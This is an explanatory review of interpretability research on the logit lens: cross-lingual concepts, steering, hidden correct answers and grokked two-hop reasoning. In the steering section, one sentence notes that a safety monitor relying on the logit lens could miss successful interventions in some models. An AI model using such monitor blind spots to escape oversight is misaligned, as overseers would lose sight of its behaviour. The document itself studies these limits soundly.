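Wendler and colleagues propose that the middle layers of Llama 2 represent concepts shared between languages, and that these concepts lie closer to English tokens because the training data contained so much English. They favour this over the more obvious interpretation, that the model translates its input into English, processes it in English, and translates the result back.

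A toy model with two-dimensional states shows how a language-neutral concept could produce English in the logit lens. The first number in each state is the strength of the concept "flower", and the second is the strength of a direction for writing Chinese. The token vectors for "flower" and 花 are (0.96, −0.28) and (0.6, 0.8), both of length 1.

| State | Logit of "flower" | Logit of 花 | Probability of 花 |
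|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0), concept only | 4.8 | 3.0 | 14% |
| (5, 4), Chinese direction added | 3.7 | 6.2 | 93% |

The first state contains nothing specific to English, yet the lens favours "flower". Later layers can produce 花 by adding only the output language, without translating from English.

To support their interpretation, Wendler and colleagues measured how closely a state h aligns with the token vectors in general. They call this measure token energy, defined by

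E(h)² = mean cos²(h, u_v) / mean cos²(u_v, u_w)

where u_v and u_w are token vectors scaled to length 1. The first mean is over all tokens and the second over all pairs of tokens. In the 80-layer model, E was only about 20% while English dominated and rose to about 30% when Chinese took over. Much of a middle-layer state therefore points in directions that have little effect on the logits. The model could use these directions to store the context or the target language, and the logit lens would barely register them.

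This makes shared concepts plausible but doesn't rule out that the model works in English. A model working in English would also need to store information other than the next word.

Nanda cautions that English words could rank higher if their token vectors are longer, because a logit depends on the vector's length as well as its angle to the state. In the toy model, doubling the length of the 花 vector would put 花 first even in the state with only the concept. In the 80-layer Llama 2, token vectors have an average length of 1.52, with a standard deviation of 0.23. If a token of average length has a logit of 10, one at the same angle whose vector is one standard deviation longer has a logit of 11.5 and is about 4.5 times as likely. Ranking the tokens by angle alone would show how much of the English lead comes from length.

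*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives evidence that directions for English words can affect a model's answer in Chinese. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). The model answered 大 ("big"), and in the middle layers the Jacobian lens showed "big" and "bigger" alongside 大. When they swapped the directions for these two English words for those of "long" and "longer", the answer changed to 长 ("long"). The word "Chinese" also appeared in the readouts, and Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model in some sense "thinks in English" and separately represents the language it should answer in.

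The length of the token vectors can't explain why the answer changed, so on this prompt the English reading was more than an artefact of the ranking. But the swap doesn't show which interpretation is right. If "big" in the lens stands for a shared concept of bigness, swapping it should have the same effect. The directions for "big" and 大 may also overlap, in which case the swap could have changed the Chinese answer directly.

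English words with several meanings could help distinguish the two interpretations. "Light" can mean "not heavy" or "not dark", but Chinese has different words for these, 轻 and 亮. If the model works through the English word, a Chinese prompt about a suitcase that is not heavy should also activate ideas related to brightness. If it works through concepts shared between languages, there is less reason to expect this. Wendler and colleagues likewise suggest building on psychological research into words that cover two concepts.

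Whether a model uses a readable word also depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question about a Spanish passage. The swap changed Sonnet 4.5's answers about the passage's language but not the language in which it continued the passage.

### Steering without a readable answer

A researcher can sometimes steer a model to the right answer even when the logit lens doesn't show that answer at any layer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* tested this with function vectors. A function vector is the average difference between a model's states on prompts with and without worked examples of a task. Adding the vector to the state on a new prompt can make the model perform the task without examples.

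The study covered 12 tasks, such as giving antonyms or past tenses, in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, for a total of 72 combinations. Steering counted as successful if the model got more than 10% of the answers right. The lens counted as successful if, at its best layer, the correct token was among the top ten for more than 10% of the examples.

In the main count, steering succeeded without a readable answer in ten combinations and failed despite a readable answer in three. A separate check began with 14 cases of successful steering without a readable answer, and 13 remained after a correction to each layer's states.

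However, this correction was the diagonal tuned lens, which can't mix coordinates. In the Llama model, it had about 8,000 parameters per layer, whereas the matrix in a full tuned lens would have almost 17 million. A full tuned lens might have made some of the 13 answers readable.

A more flexible reader, a small neural network trained as a probe, recovered the missing answer from the state in five of the ten combinations from the main count. No reader recovered it in the other five. The study also included control probes. For naming an object's colour, for example, probes had the correct colour among their top ten guesses more than 82% of the time, but the controls showed that this success came from learning which answers are common.

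The success criteria also favour steering. The lens had to show the first token of the answer at the end of the prompt, while a steered answer counted if it appeared anywhere in the generated text, which was usually limited to five tokens. A model that began with "It is cold" could therefore pass the steering test even if the lens correctly showed "It" as the next word.

The lens was also applied to the model's unsteered states, so the missing answers may not have existed yet. A function vector for antonyms has to work for both "hot" and "up", so it can't simply point towards "cold". It may instead cause later layers to compute the opposite of the input word. In line with this, even function vectors with over 90% accuracy gave an incoherent list of tokens when passed through the unembedding matrix. The vectors worked best in layers 2–8, but answers became readable only in layers 28–32.

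In the Mistral models, steering raised the logit lens's accuracy on the steered states by up to 91 percentage points. In Llama and Gemma, it barely changed the lens's accuracy on the tasks where steering had worked without a readable answer, although the steered models did produce the answers. A safety monitor that relied on the logit lens could therefore miss a successful intervention in those models.

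### The right token behind a wrong answer

A model can also give a wrong answer while the right one is readable in its middle layers. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) studied this with factual questions, such as where a person was born. They tested eight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on 500 questions each, and repeated the tests on five more Qwen models.

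The correct answer counted as readable only if its first token outscored up to eight decoys at its best layer between 40% and 90% of the model's depth. The decoys came from answers to other questions of the same kind, so a correct birthplace had to outscore other places. They were matched this way because a state that only encodes "the answer is a city" would raise the scores of many cities. With eight decoys, the correct answer would rank first 11% of the time by chance.

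Ruscio and Thompson used three methods, the logit lens, a tuned translator and a trained probe, because different methods can disagree about which answers a model has available. They also trained a control probe on random labels. They found that all three methods could read the correct token in a substantial fraction of the failures.

One explanation is that the correct token has a lower logit at the final layer than its strongest competitor. The selection margin is the correct token's logit minus the competitor's. If the correct token has a logit of 12 and the competitor has 14, the margin is −2 and the model outputs the competitor. Information about the correct answer may still have contributed to its logit of 12, so the model may have used the information behind a readable token even when it outputs a different one.

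Ruscio and Thompson then set the final state's component along the correct token's direction to the median for successful answers. In most of the models, this made the correct token the top prediction in the majority of failures. The edit doesn't always work, because the competitor's direction can overlap with the correct one. Suppose the token vectors are (1, 0) for the correct answer "Lyon" and (0.6, 0.8) for "Paris", and the edit sets the final state's first coordinate to 6. If the second coordinate is 5, "Lyon" scores 6 and "Paris" scores 7.6, so "Paris" still scores higher after the edit.

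| State | Lyon | Paris | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2) | 3 | 3.4 | Paris |
| (6, 2), after the edit | 6 | 5.2 | Lyon |
| (3, 6) | 3 | 6.6 | Paris |
| (6, 6), after the edit | 6 | 8.4 | Paris |

The edit raises both logits, and in the second case "Paris" started too far ahead. Ruscio and Thompson can calculate in advance whether the original competitor will stay ahead, but they note that the result follows from the geometry of the edit and is not an independent test of what caused the error. Adding more of a token's own direction raises its logit whatever caused the error.

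Researchers got closer to the cause by comparing different prompt formats for the same question. When one format succeeded and another failed, they copied activations from the successful run into the failing one. Copying the residual stream and the outputs of late MLPs transferred support for the correct answer, while copying late attention outputs had less consistent effects. This shows where a successful run carries useful information about the fact, but not that the failing run was using the weaker trace found with the logit lens.

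An earlier version of the study contained an error that other users of the logit lens could easily make. Common software returns the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, and Ruscio and Thompson had applied it again. The top token from the resulting logits matched the model's actual top token on 16–88% of the prompts they checked, depending on the model. After the correction, agreement rose to 96–100%.

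Even when an edit recovered the correct first token, most full answers were still wrong. Many names take more than one token, so a model that correctly begins with "San" may still continue with "Diego" when the answer is "San Francisco".

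## Reading a two-hop reasoner while it groks

A word can be readable inside a model long before the model uses it. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) observed this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, using the logit lens and interventions at successive checkpoints of a grokking transformer. The transformer had to combine two facts in a single pass, without writing out the intermediate step.

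### Composing two facts

Barack's wife is Michelle, and Michelle was born in 1964, so Barack's wife was born in 1964. Barack is the head entity, Michelle the bridge entity and 1964 the tail entity. The model receives three tokens, "Barack", "wife" and "born in", and has to predict "1964". The bridge appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

Wang and colleagues used invented entities so that the model had no outside knowledge to draw on. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each with its own token, and gave every entity 20 random relations, each linking it to another random entity. This produced 40,000 atomic facts of the form Barack–wife–Michelle. An inferred fact chains two atomic facts.

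The model trained on all the atomic facts. Of these, 95% (38,000), called composed facts, also appeared in training as parts of inferred facts. The other 2,000, called isolated facts, appeared only on their own. The in-distribution test used new combinations of composed facts, and the out-of-distribution test used combinations of isolated facts.

The model was a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 12 attention heads, trained with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1. In the main run, the training set had 7.2 inferred facts for every composed fact, or 273,600 in total. Training accuracy passed 99% at around step 14,000, after about 23 passes through the data. Until then, in-distribution test accuracy stayed at or below 9.2%. It became almost perfect after about 50 times as many steps. Out-of-distribution accuracy had not risen after 2 million steps.

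### The ratio of inferred to atomic facts

The model generalised faster when the training set had more inferred facts per composed fact. At a ratio of 18, in-distribution test accuracy reached 96.7% before training accuracy had saturated, so the delay nearly disappeared. With the ratio fixed at 9, changing the number of entities changed the size of the dataset but not the gap, measured in passes through the data, between the training and test curves. Wang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters, not its size, which they present as a correction to the idea of a critical dataset size.

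They explain the result with circuit efficiency, using the number of facts a circuit must store as a rough measure of its cost. A memorising circuit stores every atomic and inferred fact. A two-hop circuit stores the atomic facts once for the first step and needs a second copy of those it uses in the second step. For the isolated and composed facts described above, the counts are:

| Entities | Inferred facts per composed fact | Facts stored by memorising | Most facts stored by the two-hop circuit |
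|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7.2 | 313,600 | 78,000 |
| 2,000 | 18 | 724,000 | 78,000 |
| 4,000 | 7.2 | 627,200 | 156,000 |

Raising the ratio increases the capacity needed for memorisation but not for the two-hop circuit. Doubling the number of entities doubles the capacity needed for both, so neither circuit gains an advantage. This is consistent with the results on modular addition, where the rule takes about the same capacity however many examples there are. As the efficiency account predicts, stronger weight decay also sped up grokking here.

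The experiment can't separate the effect of the ratio from that of the share of possible combinations the model is trained on, though, because the two rise together. Each entity has 20 relations, so on average 19 composed facts can follow each composed fact, which allows about 722,000 inferred facts. A ratio of 7.2 covers 38% of these and a ratio of 18 covers 95%. Power and colleagues had already found that a larger share shortens the delay. Varying the number of relations per entity would show which of the two matters.

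*Grokking in the Wild* (2025) applies the finding to 2WikiMultiHopQA, a collection of multi-step questions, by adding data to raise the ratio before training a similar eight-layer model.

### A readable bridge that the model does not yet use

To find out how the model changed during the delay, Wang and colleagues analysed 300 training examples at many checkpoints of a run with a ratio of 9. The model answered these examples correctly throughout, so a change in its method would not have shown in its output. They used the logit lens to see which token ranked highest at each layer and position.

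They also used causal tracing, a form of patching, to measure whether each state affected the answer. To test a state at the position of "wife", they replaced that token with another relation that leads to a different answer, such as "mother", and copied the resulting state into the original run. The causal strength of a state is the share of examples in which the copied state changes the top answer.

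After grokking, the model split the computation at layer 5. The lower layers looked up Barack's wife and stored "Michelle" at the position of "wife", while keeping "born in" at its own position. The upper layers used both to look up her birth year, 1964.

| Measurement at layer 5 | Start of grokking | End of grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of "Michelle" in the lens at "wife" | high | high |
| Rank of "born in" in the lens at "born in" | lower | high |
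| Effect on the answer of the state at "wife" | very weak | strong |

The bridge was readable as soon as training accuracy saturated, but at first the answer hardly depended on it. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had memorised 1964 as the answer to the whole prompt and only gradually built the second lookup in its upper layers. The clearer readout of "born in" is consistent with this account, because the upper layers need that relation to retrieve the right fact about Michelle.

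A researcher using only the logit lens would probably have concluded that the model was reasoning through Michelle from the start. Causal tracing alone would have shown that the state at "wife" was becoming important, but not that it represented Michelle. Nanda and colleagues found a similar hidden change in modular addition using their excluded loss.

The bridge was readable so early because the lens was showing the answer to another training task. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, point out that a state can't depend on later tokens, so the state at "wife" is the same whether or not "born in" follows. In the atomic fact, the model has to output "Michelle" at this position.

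A variant with two-token names supports this explanation. Wang and colleagues gave each entity a first and a last name, which other entities could share. The atomic task requires only the first name at the position of the relation, but the second lookup needs both names to identify the bridge. A linear probe recovered the last name from the layer 5 state with increasing accuracy during grokking, and perfectly by the end. Generalisation took longer when more entities shared each name, but the model always generalised eventually.

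### Testing whether the state means "Michelle"

Causal tracing counts any change in the answer, so it can't distinguish a change in the bridge from damage that merely disrupts the model. Ye and colleagues used a stricter test on an eight-layer GPT-2-style model. Suppose they copy the state at "wife" into the prompt "Tom", "boss", "employer". If the state represents Michelle, the model should now output Michelle's employer, which is the correct answer to neither prompt, and only that exact answer counts as a success.

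The test almost never succeeded while the model was memorising. It succeeded once the model had generalised, mainly in the middle layers at the position of the first relation. Yet the lens could already read most bridges at layer 5 during memorisation:

| How the model reached the bridge | Memorisation | In-distribution generalisation | Generalisation to isolated first facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through a composed fact | 92.1% | 98.8% | 99.9% |
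| Through an isolated fact | 67.7% | 81.3% | 99.8% |

The first row confirms the main observation of Wang and colleagues. Ye and colleagues also report no significant difference in readability between the two kinds of fact during the middle stage. This claim is less convincing, because the gap there is 17.5 percentage points and closes as the model learns to use isolated facts in the first step. The gap was only 1.3 points when they instead patched the state into another prompt and let the model's remaining layers process it before decoding.

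They found that the similarity between states for the same bridge was a better guide to generalisation. "Barack's wife" and "Sasha's mother" both lead to Michelle, but during memorisation the model represents her differently in the two contexts. The cosine similarity between states for the same bridge rose with in-distribution test accuracy. States reached through isolated facts joined the same cluster later, when the model began to generalise to those facts.

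In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing the layer 5 state for a bridge with a state for the same bridge from another context. Early in training, this swap rarely preserved the answer. The success rate then rose alongside test accuracy, first for states from composed facts and later for states from isolated ones. Destroying the state with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was not ignoring that position.

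Similar states alone don't make the model accurate. In larger models and on three-step questions, Ye and colleagues found that the clusters settled early while accuracy improved only gradually, because the model still had to learn the next lookup.

### Facts stored in the wrong layers

When Wang and colleagues tested combinations of isolated facts, the lens again showed the right bridge at layer 5, but the model could not produce the answer. In their explanation, the lower layers store all the atomic facts, but the upper layers store only those that training examples use in the second step. If "Michelle was born in 1964" is an isolated fact, it is stored only in the lower layers, which have already run by the time the model identifies Michelle.

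This predicts that only the second fact needs to have appeared in compositions. Ye and colleagues tested the mixed cases, and Zhang and colleagues later obtained the same pattern:

| First fact | Second fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Composed | Composed | Generalises after a delay |
| Isolated | Composed | Generalises, but later still |
| Composed | Isolated | Fails |
| Isolated | Isolated | Fails |

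Ye and colleagues also removed some facts from the second step of every two-hop training example while keeping them in the first. The model then failed on test questions that needed these facts in the second step, but its other answers were unaffected. So seeing a fact only in the first step was not enough for the model to use it in the second.

Generalisation to isolated first facts was also fragile. It appeared when 80% of the atomic facts were composed facts, but not when 50% or 30% were.

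Zhang and colleagues found that, for an atomic fact, a linear map almost perfectly predicted the final state from the state at layer 5. The map did much worse at the position of the second relation in a two-hop question. This suggests that when the model learns an atomic fact, its upper layers mostly pass on an answer the lower layers have already found. The researchers then trained only the upper layers on the isolated facts, presenting each entity and relation as a pair of internal states instead of tokens. Accuracy on questions with an isolated second fact improved substantially, though the model had seen no new two-hop examples.

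Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, suggest that timing contributes to the failure. In their standard eight-layer model, the bridge became readable for isolated facts only from layer 7, too late for another lookup. The two earlier groups could read it at layer 5. Differences in training may explain the disagreement, since the layer 5 readings in Ye and colleagues' model kept improving until the last stage. Late retrieval can't explain the third row of the table, where the bridge comes from a composed fact and is ready in time.

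### Why comparison generalises

Wang and colleagues found that a standard transformer could use isolated facts in a different task, comparing two entities. The model learned values such as Barack's age (50) and Michelle's age (47), then had to complete "age", "Barack", "Michelle" with "older". Each of the 1,000 entities had 20 attributes, and each attribute had 20 possible values. The training comparisons used 90% of the atomic facts. The model again generalised late, but this time it also learned to compare entities using the other 10%, which it had never seen in a comparison.

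In a comparison, neither lookup depends on the result of the other. After grokking, the lower layers retrieved both ages in parallel, at the positions of the two names, and the upper layers compared them. Both lookups use the same lower-layer store, which also contains the isolated facts, so the model doesn't need a second copy.

With the logit lens, the two values became readable only gradually during grokking, while the bridge in the composition task was readable from the start. Token order may explain this difference. The entity comes before the attribute in the atomic facts but after it in the comparisons, so the model never had to output an age at the position of a name.

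A harder version of the task withheld some entities' attribute values. Training included comparisons between these entities and others whose values were given, and the model was then tested on comparisons between two entities with withheld values. The grokked transformer scored 99.3% and had inferred most of the missing values. GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the facts in their prompts, scored at most 37.3%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Those models date from 2023 and 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

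### Reusing the lower layers

If the model stores the second fact in the wrong layers, letting it use those layers twice should help. Wang and colleagues made the last four layers share their weights with the first four. The model then learned to compose isolated facts, though much later than it did for facts it had seen composed in training.

Kohli and colleagues studied this design, called a looped or recurrent-depth transformer, in more detail. They applied a block of four layers one, two, four or eight times. The model never composed isolated facts with one pass, but it learned to in about 7,000 epochs with two passes and about 2,000 with four. After the model had fitted its training data, test accuracy rose in two stages, first on composed facts and then on isolated ones.

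They report that the lens could not reliably read the bridge in the first stage of the looped model, which seems to contradict the earlier results. A model that has learned an atomic fact must show the bridge at its last layer, because the bridge is its answer to the atomic question. They may therefore have taken the reading before the model had learned all the atomic facts, or the bridge may have been missing only from earlier layers.

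Zhang and colleagues looped two kinds of model and trained them on both invented facts and natural-language facts from Wikidata5M, a knowledge base. These are the accuracies:

| Model and data | Both facts composed | Only first isolated | Only second isolated | Both isolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style, invented | 100% | 97% | 97% | 84% |
| Llama-style, invented | 100% | 99% | 83% | 54% |
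| GPT-style, Wikidata5M | 100% | 98% | 79% | 66% |
| Llama-style, Wikidata5M | 99% | 98% | 74% | 62% |

Looping helps a lot, but an isolated second fact usually remains harder than an isolated first one. The lower layers can look up "Michelle" again only if they recognise the internal state that represents her. Zhang and colleagues compared the bridge's state after layer 5 with the state of the bridge's own token after layer 1. The cosine similarity was almost zero in the standard model and 0.81 in the looped model.

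*Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed a model with shared weights on questions about isolated facts. The model fitted its training data by about step 100,000. Over the next 200,000 steps, the lens began to show the correct bridge consistently, but the model was again slower to use it, and its final answers became reliable only after 1 million steps.

They then added training examples that used each isolated fact in both positions, paired with composed facts. The model answered the test questions within 300,000 steps, and the bridge was readable in every correct case. They conclude that grokked and non-grokked models follow the same path, and that the long delay is the time needed to connect rarely composed facts to a path that already exists for the others. But the evidence for the path is the lens reading, so two models that both show the bridge could still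 use it differently.

When the added examples used isolated facts only in the second position, test accuracy still rose late, as in grokking, but the model reached correct answers without a bridge that the lens could read. The lens may have missed the bridge, but this model also behaved differently when the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 new facts. It memorised them but did not learn to combine them with old ones.

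Even the models with a readable bridge did this only partly. They could use a new fact in the first step almost immediately. When the new fact belonged in the second step, they found the correct bridge but needed much more training or more examples to answer. Shared weights should have made the new fact available to both steps, so storing it in reusable layers isn't enough.

### Changing the examples instead of the model

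The failure on isolated facts can be fixed without a new architecture. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard eight-layer model and added a second version of each atomic fact. For example, one had a placeholder, then "Michelle" and "born in", with "1964" as the answer. This put "Michelle" where "wife" appears in the two-hop question, and "born in" where it usually appears for a second step.

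With this format for all the atomic facts, the model eventually composed isolated facts with perfect accuracy, after a delay. Without it, accuracy stayed near zero. They also removed parts of the treatment:

| Training data | Composed facts | Isolated facts |
|---|---|---|
| New format for all atomic facts | Generalises | Generalises |
| New format for isolated facts only | Generalises | Fails |
| New format for composed facts and some isolated ones | Generalises | Generalises partly |
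| New format for all, but no two-hop examples | Fails | Fails |

The second row shows that putting the isolated facts in the right position is not enough. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the composed facts provide a link, because the model sees them both in the new format and in real two-hop examples. Since suitable examples can overcome the problem, this weakens Wang and colleagues' view that it comes from the lack of memory sharing between layers. But Venuto and Venuto measured only accuracy, so it is unclear whether the isolated facts ended up in the upper layers.

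These results come from a small graph with 200 entities and 20 relations. On the original graph with 2,000 entities, the model had begun to generalise to isolated facts but had not reached full accuracy when training stopped. Giving the new format to only some of the isolated facts produced no generalisation there.

Venuto and Venuto also tried a method from *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), which trains the model to map each bridge entity to itself. When they adapted it to the small graph and left out all two-hop examples, test accuracy stayed at zero. This is not a direct replication, because the original work used much simpler data, with a single relation in the second step.

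### More than two steps

The grokked model's circuit suggests that a language model should find the bridge in earlier layers than the answer. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in two pretrained models, GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B, using questions with two to four steps. They used Patchscopes, a method that inserts an internal state into a separate prompt so that the model's output describes it in words. They considered only questions for which the model got each individual fact and the final answer right.

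On two-step questions in Llama 3, the bridge first became readable at the subject's position at layer 4.6 on average, and the answer at the last position at layer 10.1, as expected from the circuit. On four-step questions, the final answer appeared at layer 4.2, before the first bridge at layer 5.6. A model that worked through the steps in order could not compute the answer before the first bridge.

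Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including possible answers, and that later attention layers select among them. This is easier for a pretrained model, which may have seen the subject and the answer together in its training text, than for a model trained on Wang and colleagues' random facts. Liu and colleagues' results don't contradict the two-hop circuit, but they show that we can't assume a model uses it to answer longer questions about real people and places.
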